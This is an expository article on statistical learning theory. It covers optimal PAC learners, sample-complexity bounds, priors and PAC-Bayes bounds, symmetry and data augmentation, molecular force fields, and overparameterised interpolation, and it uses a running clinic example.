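For decades, nobody knew whether improper learners could always remove the logarithm. In a 2016 journal paper, Hanneke showed that they can. His learner runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting rules. Voting helps because rules trained on different data rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose one rule is wrong about 10% of cases. It will get about ten wrong out of 100 examples it has not seen. A second rule trained on those 100 examples fits all ten, so it is probably right about most of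 the cases the first gets wrong.

Hanneke's learner needs about n^0.79 parts for n examples, or some 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and practitioners had used for decades, is also optimal. Bagging draws random samples with replacement from the training data, fits a rule to each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18·ln(2n/δ) such samples, or 233 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

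Three rules are enough to achieve the best possible average error, up to a constant. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Majority-of-Three* for the majority vote of three ERM runs, each on a separate third of the data. A single run of ERM can be worse by a factor of ln(n/d). Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) then proved the corresponding high-probability guarantee in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

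Many spaces do not require a vote. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, showed that the support vector machine is optimal for lines in the plane and their higher-dimensional equivalents when a perfect rule exists. It is an ERM that breaks ties by choosing, among the lines that separate the classes, the one farthest from the nearest points. Any set of labelled examples that no rule in H fits has a smallest subset that no rule in H fits either. The paper also showed that, under general conditions, a proper learner can avoid the extra factor of ln(1/ε) exactly when the size of that subset has a fixed limit. For lines in the plane, four examples always suffice. In the drug example it can take all 101, because a rule in H fits any 100 types that respond.

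When no rule in H is perfect, the standard analysis finds ERM optimal up to a constant. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that this conceals a loss. They treat the risk of the best rule, τ = R(h∗), as a quantity in its own right. Up to constants, the lower bound on how far any learner's risk may exceed τ is

√(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

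If τ is zero, only the second term remains, and n grows as 1/ε. If τ is large, the first term dominates, and n grows as 1/ε². Hanneke and colleagues proved that over most of the range between these cases, ERM, like every other proper learner, can exceed the first term by a factor of √ln(1/τ). If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, that factor is about 2.1. Because n grows as 1/ε² when the first term dominates, ERM can then need about 4.6 times as many examples, leaving constants aside.

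Their own improper learner avoids this factor by looking for pairs of nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Wherever two such rules disagree, exactly one is wrong, so some of their errors fall on those cases, and the cases where they agree are easier than average. The learner trains one rule for the cases where its pairs agree and another for the rest. It is optimal unless τ is very small.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) closed the remaining gap with a learner that matches the lower bound at every τ. The learner first builds a method for predicting one hidden label from all the others, then averages that method's predictions over training sets of increasing size to give each case a score. It then uses a separate part of the data to choose the score above which it predicts "yes". This last step is itself ERM over a very small space.

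A learner can also reach the best rate under noise by choosing a hypothesis from H. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) presents an optimal proper learner for when the noise has limited severity, but it requires a value for that severity in advance.

The lower bounds apply to every learner, so once H is fixed, a better algorithm can reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case. This limit is specific to problems with two labels. Bousquet and colleagues note that with more labels, two empirical risk minimisers for the same space can need very different numbers of examples, and that with infinitely many labels, some spaces are learnable only by improper learners. For a yes/no question such as the clinic's, a large reduction has to come from a different H or from knowing something about the source.

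### How loose the bounds are

All these results describe how the required number of examples grows, and they are much less useful for predicting the number itself. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, quotes a version of the ERM bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all n examples has an expected risk of at most

2(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / n

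For lines in the plane, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires about 730 examples, while the lower bounds in Hanneke's paper show that at least 27 are needed. The theory therefore leaves a 27-fold range in the number of examples needed, even for one of the simplest spaces. For the "and" rules, with d = 20, Høgsgaard's formula requires about 4,200 patients, although counting the rules has already shown that 250 are enough.

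The guarantees for the optimal learners have far larger constants. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's guarantee for the vote of three has a constant of 10⁷, so it requires about 600 million examples for the same lines. Mathiasen and colleagues' bound has a constant of 7 × 10⁸. If the best line misclassifies 10% of cases, their bound guarantees an error rate within 10 points of that only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples. These constants come from steps in the proofs, and the learners themselves may do well with ordinary amounts of data. But the theorems cannot show that a vote of three beats plain ERM on 200 patients, and splitting a small sample into thirds leaves each voter with less data to learn from.

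The guarantees are also loose because they cover the worst source, and better constants would not change that. For some sources the simple counting formula is almost exact. In the example of the 101 genetic types, it gives about 760 patients, and ERM with bad tie-breaking needs about 750. The clinic's own problem may be much easier. Suppose the gene variant predicts the response perfectly and the other 19 features are independent coin flips. With 10 patients, there is a 96% chance that the gene rule is the only one of the 40 that fits, whereas the formula gives 67. Among the "and" rules, a wrong rule can fit only if some irrelevant condition holds for every patient who responded. With 24 patients the chance of that is below 4%, so 24 are enough, whereas the formula gives 250.

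The wrong rules in this example are easy to catch because each is wrong about at least a quarter of patients. The formula requires so many more patients because it also covers sources in which many wrong rules are almost right. The clinic cannot tell from 20 records which kind of source it has, but a pharmacologist who knows how the drug works may be able to.

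## How does prior knowledge stand in for missing examples?

Suppose the pharmacologist tells the clinic that only five of its 20 features can affect how the drug works. The clinic can then discard every "and" rule that mentions any of the other 15. A rule can still require, forbid or ignore each of the five, which leaves 3⁵ = 243 rules out of 3.5 billion. If one of them is perfect, the number of patients that makes the clinic 95% sure of an error of at most 10% is

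(ln 243 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 85

instead of 250. If none is perfect, the number needed to come within 10 points of the best rule falls from 5,133 to 1,837.

The pharmacologist may also know the direction of each effect, for example that the gene variant can only help and smoking can only hinder. Each rule can then only use a feature or ignore it, so 2⁵ = 32 rules remain and 65 patients are enough. Together, these two pieces of knowledge reduce the number of patients needed by 185. But if a sixth feature matters, restricting the rules to five features adds approximation error.

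### Weighting rules instead of removing them

A pharmacologist who is fairly confident, but not certain, can keep all 3²⁰ rules and give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are a prior, and with a small change to the union bound, they reduce the number of examples needed.

The earlier calculation allowed a total failure probability of δ and gave each of the |H| rules an equal share of it, δ/|H|. The shares don't have to be equal, so let rule h have the share δ·P(h). A rule with an expected risk above ε fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than the rule's share gives

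n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that fits all n examples has an expected risk of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. This countable-hypothesis bound replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). The two terms are equal when all rules have the same weight. Unequal weights give each rule its own sample-size requirement and allow the list of rules to be infinite. Halving a rule's weight adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator, so keeping the bound at ε = 0.1 requires about seven more patients.

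Hedging therefore requires few extra patients. The clinic can spread half of the weight evenly over the 243 rules that the pharmacologist favours and the other half evenly over the rest. It then needs 92 patients instead of 85 if the perfect rule is among the 243, and 257 instead of 250 if it is not.

To get this benefit, the learner must use the weights when it chooses a rule. Several rules may fit all the records, and ERM may return one with a tiny weight. 92 patients are too few to establish much about such a rule. A learner avoids this if it returns the rule with the largest weight among those that fit, because the perfect rule also fits and so cannot have a larger weight than the rule returned.

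Weights can also express a general preference for short rules. Suppose the clinic gives 1/21 of the weight to each possible number of conditions, from none to 20, and divides it evenly among the rules with that number. If the perfect rule is one of the 760 with two conditions, 127 patients are enough, just over half the 250 needed without this preference. The worst case is a perfect rule with 13 or 14 conditions, which takes 264 patients, 14 more than without the preference.

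When no rule is perfect, the same division of δ works with Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, the version given by Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Wilson argues from bounds like this that learners should generally prefer some rules to others without excluding any. Wilson illustrates this by fitting three kinds of polynomial to data from three known curves. The polynomials were of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of x. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others at every sample size. It behaved like the degree-2 polynomial when data was scarce and like the unpenalised degree-15 polynomial when data was plentiful.

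Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) compared restriction and weighting more directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They studied yes/no functions of seven yes/no features, which have 128 possible inputs, and trained learners on 100 of them. They measured a function's complexity by how far its table of answers could be compressed, then barred the learners from any function above a chosen complexity. When this limit was below the true function's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the data. As the limit rose above that point, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data made steadily more mistakes. The formula predicts this, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. A neural network with a strong built-in preference for simple functions made about as many mistakes under a high limit as under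 the ideal one, so, unlike the random learner, it did not need someone to set the limit correctly.

### Structural risk minimisation

Individual weights are not enough for a space such as the lines in the plane, which contains too many rules for each to have a weight above zero. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, gives weights to whole classes of rules instead. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets out the method. The learner starts with a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. Class Hₖ has a finite VC dimension dₖ and a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then chooses the rule and class that minimise

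Rₙ(h) + c·√((dₖ + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where c is a constant. A rule from a richer class wins only if it reduces the training error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty shrinks as n grows, so the learner can afford richer classes when it has more data.

Suppose a learner considers classes of polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Together the classes have an infinite VC dimension, so ERM over all of them has no guarantee. With structural risk minimisation, there is a high probability that the chosen rule's expected risk exceeds that of the best rule by at most twice the penalty for the class containing the best rule. If that class has degree 3, not knowing the degree in advance adds only ln 8, about 2.1, to the terms under the square root in the penalty. But the learner doesn't know which class contains the best rule, so it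 can't calculate beforehand how many examples it will need.

Sterkenburg stresses that the guarantee is relative to the chosen classes and weights. Dividing the polynomials differently would produce equally valid guarantees that favour different rules, and the theory gives no reason to choose one division over another. No division can cover every function of a continuous feature such as blood pressure.

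### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds handle infinite spaces by assessing a whole distribution of rules. After seeing the data, the learner settles on a distribution Q over the rules and draws a rule from it for each prediction. If P is the prior, a common form of the bound holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(Q) ≤ Rₙ(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Here R(Q) and Rₙ(Q) are the expected and empirical risks averaged over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q, and measures how far the data has moved the learner from its prior. If Q is concentrated on a single rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the countable bound. If Q is spread over a group G of rules in proportion to their prior weights, the divergence is ln(1/P(G)), where P(G) is the group's total prior weight.

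The union bound penalises near-copies of a rule too heavily, and letting the learner use any of them, rather than one in particular, reduces the excess. Suppose a thousand near-copies all fit the data and each has a prior weight of one in a million. The penalty for selecting one particular rule is ln 1,000,000, about 13.8. If the learner may use any of them, the penalty falls to ln 1,000, about 6.9, because their combined prior weight is one in a thousand.

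According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), the divergence between the posterior and the prior is often the largest part of the bound because many analyses use generic priors chosen for mathematical convenience. The divergence is small only if the prior already largely favours the predictors that the data will support.

### Why the prior has to come before the data

The derivation divides up δ before anyone draws the sample, so the clinic must assign the weights beforehand too. If it could assign them afterwards, it could give a weight of 1 to the rule that memorises its 20 records. Since ln(1/1) = 0, the formula would put the rule's expected risk at no more than (ln 20)/20, or 15%. But if the features were coin flips, the rule would be wrong for about half of new patients.

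*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) explains that the prior may depend on the source of the data, provided it is chosen independently of the examples that measure the empirical risk. The pharmacologist may therefore draw on physiology, published trials or another hospital's records. The paper also shows that the prior can depend on those examples if no single one affects it much, although the bound is then larger.

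A simpler option is to split the sample. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) uses one part to train the prior and the other to measure the empirical risk, and notes that this can give much tighter bounds. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* shows that for some learning problems, a prior trained on data is necessary for a tight bound. But a clinic with 20 patients would have only about ten left to test the rule. The margin in the formula above is 0.30 at 30 examples, even with a divergence of zero.

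Wilson points out that the bounds hold for any prior fixed in advance, and that a poor prior only makes them loose.

### A prior as a penalty

Bayesian statistics reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It treats P(h) as the probability that h is the true rule, and Bayes' rule updates that probability:

P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) · P(h)

Suppose the learner chooses the most probable rule. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the negative of its logarithm, so the learner minimises

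−ln P(data | h) + ln(1/P(h))

For independent examples, the first term is a sum with one part for each example. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of its probability under h, that sum is n times the empirical risk. Dividing by n gives

Rₙ(h) + (1/n)·ln(1/P(h))

This is regularisation, which penalises less plausible rules by adding a term to their empirical risk. The term contains the same ln(1/P(h)) as the countable bound and is divided by n, so it matters less as examples accumulate.

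If the rules have numerical coefficients, the shape of the prior determines the form of the penalty. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero gives a penalty on the squared coefficients, which statisticians call ridge regression. If the noise has variance σ² and each coefficient has prior variance τ², the learner minimises the mean squared error plus σ²/(nτ²) times the sum of the squared coefficients. Wilson's penalised polynomial uses a different prior for each power of x. Its penalty multiplies the squared coefficient of xʲ by γʲ, where γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x.

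### A prior worth four examples

In the simplest case, a laboratory wants to estimate a single unknown number θ, the average change that a drug causes in some blood measurement. Each reading equals θ plus random noise with a variance of 4. Experience with similar drugs suggests that θ is probably near zero, and the laboratory expresses this as a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

Under squared loss, ERM chooses the average of the n readings, which has a mean squared error of 4/n. With the prior, the laboratory minimises

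[(y₁ − θ)² + … + (yₙ − θ)²] / 8 + θ² / 2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ̂ = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / (n + 4)

The laboratory would get the same answer by averaging its readings with four extra ones, all exactly zero. Four is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so a more confident prior with a variance of 0.25 would count as 16 extra readings.

For a given θ, the estimate has variance 4n/(n + 4)² and squared bias 16θ²/(n + 4)². The average of θ² under the prior is 1, so the mean squared error averaged over the prior is (4n + 16)/(n + 4)² = 4/(n + 4).

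| Readings | Error of the plain average | Error with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

With four readings, the prior halves the error, just as four more readings would. With 100 readings, the prior hardly matters. The reduction holds on average over many drugs whose effects follow the prior, but not for every drug. With four readings, the error is 0.25 if θ is 0 but 1.25 if θ is 2, which is worse than the error from the plain average of the readings.

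### Three routes into the learner

The laboratory can apply its prior in any of the three ways that Wang and colleagues distinguish: adding data, narrowing the model or guiding the search. It can add data by inventing four readings of zero. It can narrow the model with the penalty on θ², though this discourages large values without forbidding them. It can guide the search by starting at zero and stopping early. If each step moves the estimate halfway towards the average of the readings, the estimate is 1/2 of that average after one step, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. With four readings, stopping after one step gives exactly the same estimate as the prior did.

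One way to add images of a scarce class is to learn how images of other classes vary. Suppose a museum has a single photograph of a rare beetle, taken from above, but has photographed many common species both from above and from the side. A program can learn from those pairs how to turn a view from above into one from the side, apply that change to the rare beetle's photograph, and keep the label. Several such changes turn one photograph into many. However, the new images all share any peculiarity of the original, such as a missing leg, so they are less useful than the same number of independent photographs.

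Prototypical networks restrict the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. An embedding, which is a function learned from other tasks, turns each image into a short list of numbers so that similar images lie close together. The learner averages the K examples of each class into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose the embedding places three beetles at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and three moths at (6, 5), (7, 7) and (8, 6). The prototypes are (2, 2) and (7, 6). A new image at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 5 from the beetle prototype and 18 from the moth prototype, so the learner classifies it as a beetle. With the embedding fixed, the boundary between two classes is always a straight line, so the VC dimension in this two-dimensional example is 3, however many pixels the images have.

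To guide the search, the learner usually starts from the connection weights of a network trained on a related task and adjusts them with the few new examples. Too many steps would bring back the overfitted solution, so the learner has to stop early. The laboratory could calculate when to stop because it knew both variances. Wang and colleagues note that early stopping normally requires a separate validation set, which takes examples from an already small sample.

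### How many examples a symmetry saves

Some prior knowledge is exact. Rotating a photograph of a cell by 90 degrees does not change the kind of cell it shows, and swapping two identical atoms does not change a molecule's energy. Mathematicians call a complete set of such transformations a group, written G, and |G| is the number of transformations in it. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group with |G| = 4.

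Knowing a symmetry can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose ten of the clinic's features describe the left side of the body, the other ten describe the same things on the right, and swapping the sides doesn't change the drug's effect. Without this symmetry, the table for a yes/no function has 1,048,576 entries, one for each combination of features. With it, mirror-image patients share an entry, which leaves 524,800. This is slightly more than half because 1,024 combinations are their own mirror images. The logarithm of the number of possible functions falls in proportion to the number of entries, so the required number of patients drops from 7.3 million to 3.6 million.

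Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions. A finite symmetry group effectively multiplies the number of examples by |G|. A continuous group, such as all rotations, can save more by reducing the number of dimensions in which the function varies. However, a learner with little data may gain less than the full factor of |G|. In the analysis in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the gain approaches |G| only as the sample grows.

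A learner can use a symmetry through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of each training example with the same label. This needs no change to the learning method, but the chosen rule may still treat a new image and its turned copy differently. The alternative is to build the symmetry into the model. One way is to take any function f and replace it with its average over all the transformations:

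f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · [f(g₁x) + f(g₂x) + …]

Turning x only changes the order of the terms, so f̄ gives the same output for every turned copy, even before training.

Full augmentation is impractical when the group of symmetries is large. Ten interchangeable objects, for example, have 3,628,800 orderings. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, proved that for a class of classical estimators, a small random selection of transformations gives the full statistical benefit. Without symmetry, these estimators have error of order r/n, where r is the number of independent functions used to build the estimate. If only r_inv combinations of those functions respect the symmetry, about r/r_inv random transformations are enough, up to a constant, to reduce the error to order r_inv/n. With r = 1,000 and r_inv = 50, about 20 transformations reduce the number of examples needed by a factor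 of about 20, however large the group. But if the space of functions is rich enough, only augmentation with the full group makes the symmetry exact.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) gives a condition under which augmentation hurts a learner that cannot tell original examples from copies. The effect of augmentation also depends on how the learner makes predictions. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks on points in a ring whose labels repeated up to 12 times around the circle. An augmented network that made each prediction from a single input missed the target accuracy in cases where a network with the symmetry built in reached it. When the augmented network also averaged its predictions over the rotated copies of each new input, it matched the built-in version exactly. Adly estimated that the saving in data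 grew roughly as |G| to the power 1.28, against a predicted power of 1, but the wider of two error ranges included zero and a repeat with finer steps was inconclusive.

The difference is clearer with real images. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained an image network on nine data sets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, with and without built-in symmetry under quarter-turns. The symmetry raised accuracy by 10.26 points on average, while training the ordinary network on turned copies lowered it by 7.71. The gain from symmetry shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in images, which implies no gain at about 267,000. This trend may partly reflect differences between the nine tasks. Pre-training on a large image collection also removed the advantage.

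The exact symmetry of the labels explains only part of this result. The best network applied the same filters in all four orientations but gave its final layer information about which way up the image was. It scored 4.97 points higher than a version that discarded this information. The largest gain was 27.87 points on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright, compared with only 1.85 points on tissue slides, which have no natural orientation.

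Enforcing a symmetry strictly can therefore reduce accuracy, even with little data. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares a strict network for recognising three-dimensional shapes with relaxed versions that can depart from the symmetry during training. With a quarter of the training set, the strict network reached 48.6% accuracy and the better relaxed version reached 55.1%. The relaxed versions were also more accurate at every larger training-set size.

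### Molecular force fields

Chemists have studied symmetry and scarce data most closely in force fields, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. The training labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations that can take a lot of computation, so a method that needs fewer labels is valuable. The symmetry is exact. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A model is equivariant if its outputs rotate with its inputs, and invariant if its outputs stay the same.

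Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022), in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*, introduced an equivariant network called NequIP. They trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier model trained on 133,500. For liquid water, one version of NequIP had a force error of 11.6 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), against 40.4 for DeepMD. NequIP predicted energies less accurately than DeepMD. For liquid water its error was 1.7 meV per molecule, against 1.0 for DeepMD, and for one form of ice it was 12.7, against 0.8.

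The thousandfold difference in data overstates what symmetry contributed, since the two models differ in other ways. "133 structures" also makes the data sound scarcer than it was. A structure with N atoms supplies 3N force components and one energy, so a single structure of the 83-atom battery material in the same paper provides 250 numbers. On that material, NequIP's average force error fell steadily with more data:

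| Training structures | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8 |
| 100 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 |
| 2,500 | 4.7 |

To isolate the cause, Batzner and colleagues trained versions of NequIP on 10 to 1,000 structures of water. One version used only quantities that don't change under rotation, such as the distances between atoms. The others also used directional quantities that rotated with the molecule. These versions had lower errors at every sample size, and their errors fell faster as data was added. The difference remained when they matched the number of adjustable weights. In most earlier comparisons, a better method had lowered the learning curve without making it steeper.

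Both kinds of network respect rotation, so this did not test symmetry against no symmetry. *Position* (2026), which argues for machine learning in quantum chemistry, likewise says that nearly all competitive force fields already respect rotation and differ in how deeply the symmetry is built into the model.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four network designs, including one with no built-in rotation symmetry, on up to 34 million molecules. They found that the error fell as a power of the amount of data. When data is the limit, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, where β is the exponent.

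| Network | What it carries internally | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Positions, with no symmetry imposed | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

GemNet-OC improved faster than EGNN although it carries no vectors, so the exponents reflect more than the depth of the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, and the unconstrained network eventually overfitted. Augmentation with rotated copies prevented the overfitting, but the gap between the augmented network and eSEN kept growing as training continued. A penalty for breaking the symmetry raised the unconstrained network's data exponent only slightly.

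Building symmetry into a model does not always give lower error than data augmentation when training data is scarcest. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares the two approaches in the same architecture, on a standard collection of small molecules. The built-in version's error again fell faster as training data increased, but with the smallest training sets the augmented version sometimes had the lower error. In those cases, the built-in version does better only once there is enough data for its error to fall below the augmented version's.

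*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models without built-in rotation symmetry match the best equivariant ones when trained on large data sets, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves suggest that the gap should widen as data grows. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) also found that differences in energy error shrank with more data. With a million molecules, a network trained to represent rotations consistently had an energy error of 58 meV per atom, against 120 for one trained on rotated copies. With larger training sets of up to four million, their energy errors were similar, though the first still predicted forces better. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) recommends built-in symmetry mainly for physical consistency and small data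 sets, and sees possible advantages in efficiency and scale for learned symmetry.

Learned symmetry also remains approximate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tests whether predictions rotate correctly when the atoms do. On a scale where 1 means symmetry to the limit of numerical precision, most models with built-in rotation symmetry scored 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored close to zero. The paper recommends adding rotated copies to the training set, then repeating the test to see how much the error has fallen.

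## Why can models with more parameters than examples still predict well?

A neural network that sorts photographs can have thousands of adjustable weights for every training image. Its hypothesis space is so rich that bounds based on the VC dimension are useless, and training often continues until the network fits every example. Many such networks still predict new images well, although the argument so far implies that they should predict them badly.

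Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the experiment that drew attention to this puzzle. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels in a standard collection of photographs with random ones. Networks that predicted well when trained on the true labels also fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though the random labels had no relation to the photographs.

The networks can fit thousands of random labels, so training must be able to reach more than a small part of the hypothesis space. We therefore can't explain their good predictions by applying the usual bounds to such a small part. Regularisation doesn't explain them either, because the networks predicted only slightly worse when Zhang and colleagues switched off three common forms of it.

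Good prediction is harder to explain when labels are noisy. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong, so that even the best rule has an expected risk of 10%. A learner that interpolates (fits every training example exactly) has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its expected risk is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it has. A theorem that only shows this gap to be small therefore cannot apply. The learner may still come close to the best rule, but that depends on which of the many perfectly fitting rules it selects.

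### A regression with 20 patients

Linear regression shows how this can happen, because its average error has an exact formula. Suppose the clinic wants to predict how much the drug lowers a patient's blood pressure. It measures p independent standard normal features on each of its n = 20 patients. The true response is a weighted sum of the features (the signal) plus random noise with variance σ². The excess error is the expected squared error on a new patient minus the unavoidable σ².

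With fewer features than patients, ERM under squared loss is ordinary least squares. Its average excess error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

as long as p is at most n − 2. With 5 features this is 0.36σ², and with 18 it is 18σ². The error grows so fast because, with 18 features and only 20 patients, some weighted combination of the features usually varies very little within the sample. Least squares must estimate the effect of that combination from tiny differences between patients, so noise can produce a huge coefficient. In a new patient the combination may take an ordinary value, and the huge coefficient then ruins the prediction.

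With more than 20 features, infinitely many weighted sums fit all 20 patients exactly. A common choice among them is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent reaches this fit if it starts with every coefficient at zero, even though nobody has added a penalty. If r² is the variance of the signal, the average excess error for p above n + 1 is

σ²n / (p − n − 1) + r²(1 − n/p)

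The first term comes from noise, and it shrinks as p grows because the fit can absorb the noise with many small coefficients instead of a few large ones. The second term is the part of the signal that the fit misses. Twenty patients provide information about the true coefficients along only 20 directions in a p-dimensional space, and the minimum-norm fit has no component in any other direction. With 200 features of equal variance, noise contributes only 0.11σ², but the fit misses 90% of the signal on average.

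| Features | Error from noise | Share of signal missed | Total excess error if r² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36σ² | 0% | 0.36σ² |
| 10 | 1.11σ² | 0% | 1.11σ² |
| 18 | 18σ² | 0% | 18σ² |
| 22 | 20σ² | 9% | 20.5σ² |
| 40 | 1.05σ² | 50% | 3.55σ² |
| 200 | 0.11σ² | 90% | 4.61σ² |

For 19, 20 and 21 features, the average error is infinite. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the large-sample versions of both formulas, which lack the −1 in the denominator. Because this sample is so small, the large-sample version gives 9σ² with 18 features, half the true average.

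The error rises to a peak where the number of features is close to the number of patients, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues say it became influential through a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues, who reported it for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models, though others later found examples from decades earlier. In 2023, Curth and colleagues argued that for several of these methods, but not for deep networks, the error follows the classical U-shaped curve when model size is measured better.

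The second descent in the table does not justify adding features. Past the peak, the total never falls below about 3.5σ², ten times the error with 5 features, while a clinic that ignored every feature would have an excess error of 5σ². Adding parameters removed the instability, but the preference for the minimum-norm solution did not help the learner find the signal.

### When an exact fit is harmless

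The result changes if the features differ in strength. Suppose one strong feature with variance 1 carries the whole signal, and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 0.0004, carry none. A weak feature needs a coefficient 50 times as large to have the same typical effect, so the minimum-norm fit relies on the strong feature as much as possible and uses the weak ones to fit whatever is left unexplained. Any two patients almost always have very different combinations of weak-feature values, so a correction that makes the fit exact for one patient hardly affects predictions for anyone else.

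The strong feature's coefficient is almost the same as in ridge regression with a penalty of 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4. The weak features therefore have the same effect as the laboratory's four imaginary readings of zero. The model fits all 20 patients exactly, yet it misses only about 3% of the signal, and noise adds only about 0.04σ² to its error. If the weak features carried the signal instead, the same learner would recover almost none of it.

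Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, proved a more extreme version. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to predict well only much later. The theorem applies to noiseless data with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. Kur and colleagues built a family of norms that combine a preference for a few large coefficients with a preference for many of similar size, with a single setting controlling the mixture. As the problem grows, the learner recovers the true coefficients exactly if the setting is on one side of a threshold, but does no better than predicting zero for every case if it is on the other. Training error is zero in the limit on both sides, so a user cannot tell from it which side the learner is on.

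A model with more parameters than examples may predict well partly because of which solution its training algorithm finds among the many that fit the data. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers with few examples relative to the number of features and a fixed gap between the classes. All but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have nearly the same error, and for a wide range of settings gradient descent finds one with a lower error. An earlier analysis had concluded that good classifiers are abundant, but Chen and El Alaoui attribute the disagreement to signal strength, since that conclusion requires the gap between the classes to grow with the number of features.

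That preference can also be wrong for the task, even if it sounds reasonable. The literature calls interpolation of noisy data benign if the error approaches the best possible as data accumulates, tempered if it levels off above that, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose a nearly smoothest function through every data point, with a fixed number of features. For a range of smoothness measures, their error exceeds the best possible by at least a fixed amount, however large the sample becomes. A smooth function that passes through a badly mismeasured point must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around it. More data shrinks each neighbourhood but adds more of them, so together they still cover a fixed share of new cases. In the clinic's example, 10,000 weak features kept new patients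 well away from these neighbourhoods, but with three or four features, new patients often fall inside them.

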